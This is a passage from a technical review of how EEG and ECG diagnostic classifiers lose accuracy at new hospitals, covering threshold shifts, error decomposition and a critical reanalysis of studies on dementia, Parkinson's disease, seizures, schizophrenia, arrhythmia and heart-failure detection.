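The low average bias does not guarantee a good prediction for one hospital. With the ResNet, a leave-source-out estimate of 0.90 would typically be wrong by about 0.14 in either direction, so a clinic might see 0.76. The SD is uncertain because there are only five hospitals. The runs also share most of their training data, and each hospital's average excludes diagnoses it lacks, so the AUROC covers slightly different diseases at different hospitals.

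Leave-source-out estimates can also be too pessimistic. Each validation model was trained on three sources and the final model on four, so the final model had more varied training data. The effect would be greater with only two or three hospitals, because leaving one out removes much of the variety.

K-fold is still the right method for a group of hospitals that plan to use the classifier only on their own future patients. It overestimates performance when the classifier will be used at other hospitals. Part of the overestimate may arise because a network can easily identify which hospital an ECG came from and reproduce that hospital's labelling habits.

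Leinonen and colleagues also tested the more common situation in which developers have data from one source. They compared five-fold cross-validation at that source with results at the other four. For the ResNet, cross-validation overestimated the AUROC averaged over diagnoses. The average overestimate ranged from 0.013 with training data from Georgia to 0.071 with training data from Shandong. When they instead pooled all combinations of recording and diagnosis into one AUROC, the overestimate rose to between 0.048 and 0.154. The pooled AUROC is also higher when a model gives higher scores to common diagnoses, so it falls when different diagnoses are common at the new hospital.

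### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

A drop in balanced accuracy can mean that the classifier no longer ranks ill people above healthy ones, or that it still does but the threshold is in the wrong place. A new threshold can fix only the second problem. *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of each. Its model estimates the activity of 46 brain regions from the scalp EEG and classifies people from those estimates, so it can accept different montages. The researchers trained it on one cohort and applied it to another without adjustment, using a threshold of 0.5.

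| Condition | Training cohort (ill / controls) | New cohort (ill / controls) | AUROC in new cohort | Balanced accuracy in new cohort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 24 / 29 | 11 / 75 | 0.724 | 0.548 |
| First-episode psychosis | 50 / 32 | 31 / 30 | 0.542 | 0.543 |

For depression, the model ranked people fairly well, but its yes-or-no decisions were barely better than chance. A rough calculation indicates how much a better threshold could recover. Suppose that the scores of patients and controls follow bell curves of equal width, whose centres are D standard deviations apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

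AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

best balanced accuracy = Φ(D/2)

An AUROC of 0.724 corresponds to a D of 0.84 and a best balanced accuracy of about 0.66, so the fixed threshold lowered balanced accuracy by around 0.11. A threshold about 1.6 standard deviations from the best position would produce the observed 0.548. It would label almost everyone the same way, for example by detecting 98% of patients but correctly classifying only 12% of controls.

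For psychosis, an AUROC of 0.542 allows a best balanced accuracy of only about 0.53 under the same assumptions, so changing the threshold would not improve on the observed 0.543. The model failed to rank people correctly, although its AUROC on held-out people in the training cohort had been 0.794. The same research team published both psychosis cohorts, so practices probably differed less than they would between two unrelated hospitals. Wang and colleagues conclude that what the model learned was specific to the first cohort.

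The small cohorts make these conclusions uncertain. The reported spread of ±0.042 for depression covers only three training runs tested on the same 86 people. A standard formula for the uncertainty due to the choice of people gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.90, which is wide because only 11 of the 86 had depression. The interval for psychosis is about 0.40 to 0.69, so the two overlap. The depression model had also scored only 0.622 on held-out people from its own training cohort, tested in groups of 11. Its higher score at the new hospital is more likely due to chance than to the move.

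A clinic that wants to separate the two problems can calculate the AUROC first and then choose a threshold using some of its labelled patients. It has to measure balanced accuracy on different patients, because a threshold chosen and tested on the same 11 people would look better than it is.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Performance can fall because the target sees more patients of a kind that the classifier already found difficult, or because the classifier does worse on the same kind of patient. Investigators can separate these if they know some characteristics x of each patient, such as age, sex and reason for referral. Let r_S(x) be the classifier's error rate on source patients with characteristics x, and r_T(x) its error rate on similar target patients. E_S and E_T are averages over the source's and the target's mix of patients. The rise in error is then:

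E_T[r_T(x)] − E_S[r_S(x)] = (E_T[r_S(x)] − E_S[r_S(x)]) + (E_T[r_T(x)] − E_T[r_S(x)])

The first bracket is the effect of patient mix. The second is the effect of a changed relation between recordings, patient characteristics and labels. An invented example has two age groups:

| Age | Share of source patients | Share of target patients | Error at source | Error at target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
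| Under 60 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

The overall error is 14% at the source and 28.8% at the target, a rise of 14.8 points. If each patient group had the same error rate at the target as at the source, the target's overall error would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. The change in patient mix therefore accounts for 8 points of the rise, and the changed relation for the other 6.8.

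The result depends on the order of the calculation. If investigators first apply the target's error rates to the source's mix of patients, the error is 17.6%. The changed relation then accounts for 3.6 points and patient mix for 11.2. Both orders are correct, and some researchers report the average of the two results.

With many characteristics, investigators cannot fill in a table for every combination. Instead, they weight each source patient by how much more common similar patients are at the target. In the example, each younger patient has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each older patient a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted error at the source is 22%, as before. But the weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the older patients are 20% of the source sample and carry 60% of the weight. As a result, 1,000 source patients provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones.

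A classifier that tells the hospitals apart can supply these weights. If it is given equal numbers of patients from each hospital and assigns a source patient a probability c of coming from the target, that patient's weight is c/(1 − c). This fails when the classifier is nearly perfect, as it was for Zare's EEGs and Leinonen and colleagues' ECGs, because every source patient then has a c close to 0 and none resembles the target patients. Investigators therefore have to leave out the raw signal and use coarser information, such as age and referral.

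The second part includes the effect of anything missing from x, such as different amplifiers, different labelling rules, and unrecorded medication. In the sepsis example from Butler and colleagues, where the hospitals used different monitors, almost the whole drop would fall into the second part. Investigators would still have to compare measurements and labels to find the cause.

When the disease causes the signal, it often makes more sense to adjust for diagnosis first. In Wang and colleagues' data, 45% of the training cohort but 13% of the new cohort had depression. This difference in prevalence alone does not alter AUROC or balanced accuracy, so a drop in either must come from a change within the groups, such as milder illness or different equipment.

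Some patients at the target hospital may have no counterpart at the source. If a hospital with a children's ward adopts a classifier trained on adults, the source data provide no error rate for children, and no weighting can produce one. Investigators can limit the comparison to ages that both hospitals treat and report the children's error separately. To find out whether the children are simply harder to diagnose, they would have to train a classifier on local children and compare its error with the original classifier's, much as Peh and colleagues compared systems trained locally and elsewhere.

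## How much accuracy EEG classifiers lose at a new hospital

Researchers measure the loss against two baselines. The home score is the classifier's result on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. The local score is the result of a similar classifier trained and tested on the new hospital's own patients. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 at home and 0.80 at a new hospital, where a locally trained one reaches 0.82. It has lost 0.10 against the home score but only 0.02 against the local score, because the new hospital's patients are harder to classify with any model. Peh and colleagues saw this pattern in Singapore when they studied EEG slowing.

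### Dementia

In *Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers*, Belloli, Bruno and colleagues (2026) used EEGs from six centres in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Turkey. The text gives 739 participants, but the participant table adds up to 764. The São Paulo centre recorded 21 channels at 200 samples a second, while the Argentine centre recorded 128 at 2,048.

The researchers filtered every recording to 0.5–45 Hz, resampled it to 250 Hz and converted it to the average reference. They calculated 23 measures, such as the strength of each rhythm and the irregularity of the signal, and summarised each by its average and its variation across electrodes and over time. This gave 92 numbers per person, however many electrodes the centre used. The researchers classified people from these numbers with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They kept its default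 settings to avoid tuning it to particular splits of the data.

Four centres had both Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. For each centre, the table gives the AUROC of a classifier trained on people from that centre, on people from all four centres, and on people from the other three, with no data from the test centre. The final column gives an estimate, calculated from the reported ages, of the AUROC of a classifier that uses only age.

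| Centre | Alzheimer's / healthy | Own centre | All centres | Other centres | Age alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chile, first | 19 / 27 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Chile, second | 38 / 30 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Izmir, Turkey | 97 / 98 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| São Paulo, Brazil | 78 / 91 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Classifiers trained at other centres had the same average AUROC as locally trained ones, 0.78. The two Chilean centres were easier tests because they used the same make of amplifier and the classifier tested at each had been trained on data from the other. Izmir and São Paulo used different equipment from the rest, and AUROC fell by 0.05 in Izmir and rose by 0.02 in São Paulo.

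The yes-or-no decisions transferred less well. At the first Chilean centre, the local classifier flagged 54% of patients and 22% of healthy people, while the one trained elsewhere flagged 21% and 2%, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.59. In São Paulo, the local classifier flagged 63% and 25%, while the one trained elsewhere flagged 86% and 56%, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Both training sets had almost equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so prevalence in the training data doesn't explain the errors. The scores shifted down at the Chilean centre and up in São Paulo, so no single new threshold would suit both.

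At the first Chilean centre, the mean squared difference between the probabilities from the classifier trained elsewhere and perfectly calibrated ones was 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. Belloli and colleagues nevertheless describe the probabilities as well calibrated.

Age could account for part of the good ranking. The estimates in the last column assume that ages follow bell curves, with means m and standard deviations s:

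AUROC from age = Φ((m_ill − m_healthy) / √(s_ill² + s_healthy²))

In São Paulo, the patients had a mean age of 80.9 and the healthy people 60.6, so age alone would separate the two groups better than the EEG did. The EEG slows slightly in old age and much more in Alzheimer's disease. Patients were older than the healthy people at all four centres, so a classifier that partly estimated age would do well at each of them, and external validation would not reveal the bias.

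The classifier probably detects more than age. People with higher predicted probabilities did worse on memory and language tests even after Belloli and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education. At the first Chilean centre, where the age gap between patients and healthy people was only four years, the classifier trained elsewhere had an AUROC 0.07 higher than the estimate for age alone. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age would give a fairer AUROC.

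Classifiers for mild cognitive impairment transferred poorly. Only Izmir and the Colombian centre had such patients, so each centre's outside classifier was trained only at the other. In Izmir the AUROC was 0.68 with local training and 0.57 after training on 120 Colombians. The Colombian classifier flagged 80% of Izmir's patients but also 74% of its healthy participants. In Colombia the AUROC was 0.52 with either kind of training, so transfer caused no loss, but the local classifier was already at chance. Izmir's patients were eight years older than its healthy participants and Colombia's were three years older, which may be why the condition seemed detectable only in Izmir. Mishra and colleagues' networks also fell to chance or near it when trained on GENEEG and tested on CAUEEG, or the reverse.

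Classifiers could not separate frontotemporal dementia from Alzheimer's disease at either centre that had both groups. The AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.56 with every kind of training.

### Parkinson's disease

Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, studied 285 people in five American cohorts. They trained a small convolutional network on every combination of one to four cohorts and tested it on each cohort left out, for a total of 75 tests. The network classifies one electrode at a time, so it needs no fixed montage. Its input is a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is over time, and the program averages the results for each person.

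The table gives accuracy when the program uses all electrodes. The last column is balanced accuracy, calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy, recall and precision.

| Test cohort | Parkinson's / controls | Always guessing the larger group | Trained on one cohort | Trained on three | Trained on all four others | Balanced accuracy, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico | 27 / 29 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
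| Iowa | 81 / 41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| San Diego | 15 / 16 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Oregon | 38 / 21 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| South Dakota | 13 / 4 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

With one training cohort, accuracy averaged 0.68, only 0.06 above always guessing the larger group. It rose to 0.72 with two cohorts and 0.73 with three, then fell to 0.71 with four. Most of the gain from more varied training data came from adding the second cohort, and adding the fourth lowered accuracy in New Mexico by 14 points. Each figure for four cohorts comes from a single training run, so some of these changes are noise.

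The abstract highlights an accuracy of 94.1% on a held-out cohort. This is the average for South Dakota with three training cohorts and eight selected electrodes, and it is the highest of the 80 averages that the paper reports for different cohorts and settings. It equals 16 correct out of 17 people, while labelling everyone as ill would get 13 right.

Rasmussen and colleagues emphasise that transfer between two sites can work better in one direction than in the other. Networks trained on data that included New Mexico averaged 0.88 accuracy in South Dakota, but those trained on data that included South Dakota averaged 0.61 in New Mexico. Many of these networks were also trained on other cohorts, so the figures do not describe transfer between these two sites alone.

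Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the proportion of patients in the test cohorts. Networks trained on a single cohort labelled most people as ill, and in New Mexico they flagged 92% of patients and about 76% of controls. A classifier that flagged 90% of patients and 60% of controls at both sites would be 78% accurate in South Dakota, where 13 of 17 people have Parkinson's disease, and 64% accurate in New Mexico, where 27 of 56 do.

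The results from Iowa and Oregon support this explanation. About two thirds of the people in each cohort have Parkinson's disease, and accuracy was similar in both directions, at 0.69 from Iowa to Oregon and 0.73 from Oregon to Iowa, even though Oregon's patients had much more severe movement symptoms (a mean score of 32.5 on a standard scale, compared with 13.4 in Iowa). Some asymmetry is still likely to be real, since a network trained on South Dakota's 17 people has far less data to learn from than one trained on Iowa's 122.

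The paper describes accuracy within each cohort as strong but tabulates only the results across cohorts, so the loss in accuracy cannot be calculated. In most test splits, a classifier identified the source cohort with more than 90% accuracy, much like Zare's dataset-identity probes.

### Normal and abnormal recordings

Khan and colleagues found the largest drop in this section when they trained two convolutional networks on the Temple recordings and tested them, without adjustment, on 185 recordings from the Pakistani NMT dataset. The deep network's AUROC fell from 0.92 on Temple's own test recordings to 0.46, and the shallow network's fell from 0.93 to 0.48. Their accuracy was 48% and 45%, respectively, below the 51% that comes from calling every recording normal. A deep network trained on NMT reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the same recordings, so the recordings did contain usable information.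 Khan and colleagues report a similar drop when training on NMT and testing on Temple, but give no figures.

With 90 abnormal and 95 normal recordings, random scores would give an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases, so an AUROC slightly below 0.5 does not mean that the networks had learned to rank the recordings backwards. They had lost all ability to rank abnormal recordings above normal ones, so a new threshold would not have helped.

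Khan and colleagues had already converted NMT to the average reference and resampled both datasets to 100 Hz. Differences in age and hardware between the two hospitals could hinder transfer, but would more naturally cause a partial loss of accuracy than a complete one. Peh and colleagues' slowing detector, trained on data from other hospitals, still worked at Fortis Hospital in Mumbai, where both patients and equipment also differed from Temple's. A mismatch in voltage scale between the Temple and NMT files could cause a complete failure, because the networks' preprocessing clipped and scaled the voltages and the shallow network relies on signal strength. Comparing the typical amplitude in the two datasets would quickly test this.

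Training at Temple still appeared to help the deep network. When Khan and colleagues continued its training on labelled NMT recordings, it reached 82% accuracy, compared with 77% for a network trained from scratch on NMT. The gain is uncertain because it amounts to about nine of the 185 test recordings, and achieving it required more than 2,000 labelled recordings from the target hospital.

### Seizures

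Seizure detectors classify short pieces of a long recording, usually a few seconds each. In *PySeizure*, Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues (2025) used one-second pieces from CHB-MIT, the Boston dataset of young patients, and from the Temple seizure corpus, which has 613 patients. They converted both to bipolar channels at 256 Hz, trained seven kinds of classifier and averaged their outputs. They kept each patient's data on one side of every split and used no target data in the transfer tests. The table gives AUROC for the simplest classifier, a ConvLSTM network (which combines convolution with a memory of earlier signal), and the averaged outputs of all seven.

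| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | ConvLSTM | Average of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHB-MIT | CHB-MIT | 0.868 | 0.907 | 0.904 |
| Temple | Temple | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| CHB-MIT | Temple | 0.590 | 0.616 | 0.615 |
| Temple | CHB-MIT | 0.661 | 0.566 | 0.644 |

The abstract reports strong transfer from Temple to CHB-MIT, with an AUROC of 0.762. The detailed results give 0.644, which is more plausible because no single classifier in those results exceeds 0.673.

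The classifiers trained at Temple did not transfer well, even though Temple had many more patients. The more complex ConvLSTM was far better than logistic regression on Temple's own patients but worse on CHB-MIT. The Temple-to-CHB-MIT results are imprecise, because the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across the three test groups.

Part of the loss in seizure detection comes from misplaced thresholds. Chybowski and colleagues cite another detector, which Peh's team trained on three-second segments of the Temple corpus. It flagged seizures much less readily on CHB-MIT than on Temple data, so its sensitivity fell from 0.89 to 0.37 while its specificity rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66.

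Rehman and Mun (2026), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol*, report a smaller loss between CHB-MIT and a dataset from Siena, Italy. Their classifiers, which combine many decision trees, had an AUROC of up to 0.998 for six young patients from CHB-MIT and between 0.83 and 0.86 for 12 adults from Siena. The best detector caught 35 of the 37 seizures in the Siena data. Three features of the study make the comparison unreliable.

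- The home score may be inflated. One of the most influential inputs on CHB-MIT is called "overlap_frac". Rehman and Mun labelled a five-second window as a seizure if at least half of it overlapped a marked seizure, so an input holding that fraction would give the classifier the answer.
- The Siena score may not measure transfer. The paper describes applying the trained classifiers to Siena, but also reports testing on one Siena patient at a time, which normally means training on the others. The important inputs at Siena also come from single electrodes such as T3, whereas those at CHB-MIT come from bipolar pairs such as FT9–FT10. A classifier trained on the Boston inputs could not use inputs that it never received, so the researchers probably trained new classifiers on Siena's patients.
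- The detector that caught 35 seizures had a specificity of 0.83. A day of recording contains about 34,560 overlapping windows, and a false-positive rate of 17% would mark nearly 5,900 of them as seizures. The abstract's zero false alarms per day apply only to CHB-MIT.

### Routine EEGs and the SCORE-AI system

SCORE-AI classifies a routine EEG as normal or as showing one or more of four kinds of abnormality: localized epileptic discharges, widespread epileptic discharges, other localized abnormal activity, such as slowing, and other widespread abnormal activity. Its developers trained it on about 30,000 EEGs labelled by specialists.

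*Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence* (Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues, 2024) tested SCORE-AI, without adapting it to data from the new hospital, on 104 patients from a different region, whose hospital used different equipment and settings. Half of the EEGs were normal, and the rest were split equally among the four kinds of abnormality. SCORE-AI had an accuracy of 92%, compared with 94% for three experts who read the same recordings without other information. It did not differ significantly from the experts on any measure.

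The 92% accuracy is probably less impressive than it looks. Its confidence interval is 90% to 94%, but 104 separate yes-or-no decisions would give roughly 85% to 96%, so the figure seems to pool several decisions per recording. Each kind of abnormality appears in only 13 of the 104 recordings, so a program that never reported a given kind would be right about it 87.5% of the time. This objection doesn't undermine the comparison with experts, which uses the same measure.

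The system misclassified seven of 52 recordings that were apparently all normal. Four of these errors were among the 14 recordings with normal variants, which are harmless patterns that resemble abnormalities, and three were among the other 38. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a hospital with many recordings of normal variants might see more false alarms. Two of the researchers work for Holberg EEG, which developed the system.

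### Schizophrenia

*Deep Learning Versus Classical Machine Learning for Schizophrenia Detection from EEG* (2026) describes classifiers trained on one small public dataset and tested on another. The training data came from 153 people in an African dataset, 76 of them with schizophrenia. The test data came from 84 adolescents at another institution, 45 of them with symptoms of schizophrenia. The researchers reduced both datasets to the same 16 channels, filtered them to 0.5–45 Hz and resampled them to 250 Hz.

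EEGNet's accuracy fell from 70.7% at the original institution to 54.6% on the adolescents, and a random forest with 212 hand-designed features fell from 66.8% to 45.4%. Labelling every adolescent as ill would score 53.6%, so neither classifier was useful. The study doesn't report the accuracy of classifiers trained and tested on the adolescents, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 16 to 21 point fall came from transfer and how much from a harder group of patients. Adolescents' EEGs are still maturing, and the two institutions may also have applied the diagnosis differently.

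The researchers then tried correlation alignment on the random forest's features. This method uses the target's recordings but not their diagnoses. It changes the source features X_S so that they vary and correlate with one another as the target's features do:

X_S′ = X_S · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2)

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, which describe how much each feature varies and how it varies with the others. Multiplying the source features by C_S^(−1/2) removes their correlations, and multiplying the result by C_T^(1/2) adds the target's. The classifier then trains on the transformed features.

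Correlation alignment raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, which left it below chance. This may be because the method matches the covariance of the features but not their averages. The random forest's measures of rhythm strength are logarithms, so an amplifier that records every voltage twice as large adds the same constant to all of them. This shifts the averages but leaves the covariance unchanged, so correlation alignment cannot correct it. The method also cannot correct a difference in how doctors diagnose schizophrenia.

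### Comparing the losses

These results use different measures and baselines. For the studies that report an AUROC for both a local classifier and one trained elsewhere, a common scale is the share of the local classifier's advantage over chance that survives the move:

share kept = (AUROC trained elsewhere − 0.5) ÷ (local AUROC − 0.5)

| Task | Training centres | Test centre | Local AUROC | AUROC trained elsewhere | Share kept |
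| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease | Three others | Average of four | 0.78 | 0.78 | all |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Colombia | Izmir | 0.68 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Abnormal EEG | Temple | Rawalpindi | 0.84 | 0.46 | none |
| Seizures | CHB-MIT | Temple | 0.86 | 0.62 | 32% |
| Seizures | Temple | CHB-MIT | 0.90 | 0.64 | 36% |

Peh and colleagues' slowing detector kept at least 90% of the local advantage at three hospitals and 3% at Lokmanya Tilak. These figures use the same scale, with balanced accuracy in place of AUROC.

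The classifiers that transferred well had several training centres or, like SCORE-AI, a very large collection of expert labels. Every classifier in the table with a single training centre lost most of its advantage. But the tasks also differ, so the table doesn't show how much of this is due to the training data and how much to the disease. For example, the training data came from three centres for Alzheimer's disease and only one for mild cognitive impairment, but Alzheimer's disease also changes the EEG more. Only the Parkinson's study varied the number of training cohorts within one task, and it found a modest gain from adding more. Peh and colleagues trained their detector on data from several hospitals, but sweat and unfamiliar equipment still reduced its performance at Lokmanya Tilak.

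Classifiers also seem to transfer better when a neurologist can see the abnormality in the tracing, as with the widespread slowing of Alzheimer's disease and the discharges that SCORE-AI reports. They can then learn the same pattern at every hospital. Psychiatric diagnoses have no agreed visible pattern, and severity can vary widely within one diagnosis, as it did across the seven depression sites of Wong and colleagues. Seizures are an exception. They are often obvious to an expert, but the detectors still lost about two thirds of their advantage. Possible reasons are that one-second pieces are too short to show how a seizure develops and that the Boston dataset consists largely of children.

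Expert labels are not enough either. Two neurologists agreed on every NMT label, and the networks from Temple still failed completely.

In most of these studies, equipment, patient age and disease severity all changed together, and no study recorded the same patients at two hospitals. Researchers could learn more from existing data by keeping one target cohort fixed, training on different sources matched for age and number of patients, and reporting the local score each time. Rasmussen and colleagues' 75 tests come closest to this, but their cohorts range from 17 to 122 people, so one source may give better results only because it is larger.

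## How much accuracy ECG classifiers lose at a new hospital

ECG classifiers should transfer between hospitals more easily than EEG classifiers. Hospitals almost everywhere record the same twelve ECG leads for about ten seconds, whereas EEG laboratories choose their own montage, reference and recording length. The QRS complex is large enough to stand out from most interference. Researchers also have far more ECG data. TUAB has 2,993 EEGs, while the PhysioNet Challenges produced a collection of 88,253 ECGs from seven institutions in four countries, according to *ECG-Mamba*.

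The common format removes some acquisition shift, such as missing leads, but not the differences in machines, patients and labels.

### Public datasets with the same format

In *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues (2023) trained two convolutional networks on one dataset at a time, using PTB-XL, Georgia and an enlarged version of Chapman. They then tested the networks on held-out recordings from the training dataset and on the other two datasets. All three contain 12-lead, ten-second ECGs sampled 500 times a second. The files used different voltage scales, so the researchers divided each ECG by its largest absolute value. Each classification task had roughly 950 to 1,500 recordings per dataset, matched for age and sex as far as possible.

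On new datasets, balanced accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for telling atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm, and from 0.70 to 0.65 for telling people over 50 from younger ones. It fell by 0.04 for detecting first-degree block, a delay in the signal between the heart's upper and lower chambers, and by 0.08 for recognising a person's sex. Each dataset served in turn as source and target, so the average score for classifiers tested on their source dataset is also the average for classifiers trained and tested on the target dataset. Harder patients in the new datasets therefore can't explain the loss.

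Labelling shift can hardly explain the largest loss, which was for sex, because hospitals record sex in much the same way everywhere. Age differences can't explain much of it either, because of the age matching. That leaves differences in the signal or in the patients' health. PTB-XL was recorded on Schiller machines and Chapman on General Electric machines. When Plagwitz and colleagues arranged recordings by similarity, without using any labels, the recordings grouped partly by rhythm and partly by dataset.

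In the 2020 PhysioNet Challenge, teams submitted programs and the organisers ran them on hidden recordings. *A Cross-Stage Partial Network and a Cross-Attention-Based Transformer* lists six named source databases and one undisclosed one. The six named databases total 43,101 recordings, the same number that teams could train on, so the undisclosed database was new to every program. On the contest's scale, perfect labels score 1 and labelling every ECG normal scores 0. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* reports a score of 0.426 on the validation recordings and 0.298 on the full test set, which put its team 12th of 41.

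That is a loss of 30%, but it doesn't measure the effect of a new hospital alone. Teams could use their validation scores to choose between versions of a program, which makes those scores optimistic. Leinonen and colleagues isolated the effect better and found an average AUROC loss of 0.04 to 0.11 at a new source, depending on the model.

Transfer between two hospitals in the same Chinese province went much better. In *S2M2ECG*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort ECGs into four groups: slow normal rhythm, normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and fast rhythms. The table gives F1 scores.

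| Trained on | Tested on Chapman | Tested on Ningbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| Ningbo | 0.922 | 0.926 |

The network trained on Ningbo did slightly better at Chapman than the network trained there, probably because it had 27,924 training recordings and the Chapman network had 8,176. The Chapman network lost 0.009 at Ningbo.

These hospitals were unusually well matched. *Higher-dimensional embedding of time-series data for machine learning* describes one public database that contains the recordings from both, and Plagwitz and colleagues state that its ECGs came from General Electric machines. The four broad groups also hid a difference in labelling, since Ningbo's atrial fibrillation cases are probably labelled as atrial flutter in the PhysioNet data. Zhang and colleagues used the same 34,905 Ningbo recordings and had a fibrillation group, so that group must contain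 the recordings labelled as flutter.

### Labelling single heartbeats

Some classifiers label every beat in a long recording instead of giving one diagnosis per ECG. *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that receives ten seconds of ECG as both a signal and an image. A separate program finds the beats, and the model labels each one as normal, supraventricular (an early beat from above the lower chambers), ventricular (an early beat from the lower chambers) or a fusion of normal and ventricular.

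The model was trained on one of four datasets and tested on all four, with no adjustment to the new data. Two datasets are from the MIT-BIH collection in Boston, INCART is from St Petersburg, and VitalDB was recorded during surgery. The table gives micro-F1, which here equals the share of beats labelled correctly.

| Trained on | MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | MIT-BIH Supraventricular | INCART | VitalDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
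| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| MIT-BIH Supraventricular | 0.935 | 0.953 | 0.871 | 0.648 |
| INCART | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.979 | 0.674 |
| VitalDB | 0.584 | 0.094 | 0.721 | 0.902 |
| Calling every beat normal | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.862 | 0.674 |

The last row is inferred from the scores of a support vector machine, a simpler classifier in the same study. It scored exactly 0.6735 on VitalDB after training on each of the other three datasets, as it would if it called every beat normal. The figures for the other columns come from similar repeated scores.

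The model beat this trivial rule in only five of its twelve transfers, and in two of those by less than 0.01. It averaged 0.698 over the twelve, while the rule would average 0.827. Li and colleagues say their model loses less accuracy than the alternatives, which is true compared with a standard neural network (0.457). The support vector machine averaged about 0.80, but mostly by ignoring abnormal beats, so its higher score doesn't make it more useful.

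Accuracy also depended heavily on the direction of transfer. A model trained on INCART labelled 92% of beats correctly in MIT-BIH Arrhythmia, but a model trained on MIT-BIH Arrhythmia labelled only 55% correctly in INCART. Differences in the mix of beats explain some of this asymmetry. Supraventricular beats make up 29% of VitalDB and 7% of the MIT-BIH Supraventricular dataset. Li and colleagues note that the model trained on VitalDB predicted one abnormal class far too often. If it had called every beat in the Supraventricular dataset supraventricular, it would have been right about 7% of the time, close to its actual accuracy of 9%.

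Li and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the datasets rather than any one model, because the other two classifiers also showed it. But its direction depended on the model. The standard neural network scored 0.864 when trained on MIT-BIH Arrhythmia and tested on INCART, and 0.420 in reverse, the opposite of DeepArrhythmia's pattern. Labeling every beat normal would also score almost exactly 0.864.

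A mismatch in sampling rate may have contributed to the loss of accuracy. When DeepArrhythmia's confidence is low, it receives extra measurements, including the number of samples between beats. A recorder with a lower sampling rate takes fewer samples in the same time, so a normal beat can look early. The measurements also include each interval relative to the recording's usual rhythm, which doesn't depend on the sampling rate, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

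### Diseases diagnosed by imaging

For some diseases, the label comes from an imaging test instead of a doctor's reading of the ECG. One is a weak left ventricle, in which the heart's main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Doctors measure this ejection fraction with ultrasound. The ECG has no single visible sign of the weakness, so a classifier could find patients doctors would not otherwise send for a scan.

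Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, trained a classifier on 10,142 patients from seven sites. They fixed the model and its threshold before testing it on 4,092 patients from three other sites. Several of the researchers work for Walkky, a Boston company.

| Test patients | Number | With a weak ventricle | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
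| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New patients at the training sites | 3,295 | 8.7% | 0.880 | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| All three unseen sites | 4,092 | 8.7% | 0.878 | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Sharp HealthCare, San Diego | 1,342 | 9.3% | 0.917 | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| Sanford Health, Sioux Falls | 1,500 | 8.0% | 0.873 | 76.7% | 83.0% |
| Texas Health Resources, Fort Worth | 1,250 | 9.0% | 0.836 | 77.7% | 77.9% |

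On average, the classifier lost no accuracy at the three unseen sites, but these belong to the same three health systems as the seven training sites. Sites within a system often share equipment contracts, software, staff training and referral rules, and all three systems supplied data through one company with one set of inclusion criteria. The result is good evidence that the classifier would work at another site in these systems, but much weaker evidence that it would work at a hospital in a fourth system.

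The results at individual sites fit this pattern. Sharp contributed four of the seven training sites, Sanford two and Texas Health one, and the AUROC at the unseen site was highest for Sharp and lowest for Texas Health. The 0.081 gap between Sharp and Texas Health would be hard to get by chance with about 120 ill patients at each site. Three sites are too few to establish a trend, and the Texas patients may have been harder to classify. The researchers could test this with their existing data by training on two systems and testing on the third.

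Other networks in the study also performed about as well at the unseen sites. A copy of an established convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.854 at the training sites and 0.853 at the unseen ones. This suggests that the scores held because the sites were alike, rather than because the new architecture was especially robust. Ozek and colleagues also cite a validation at four US institutions that confirmed the performance of an approved version of the older network.

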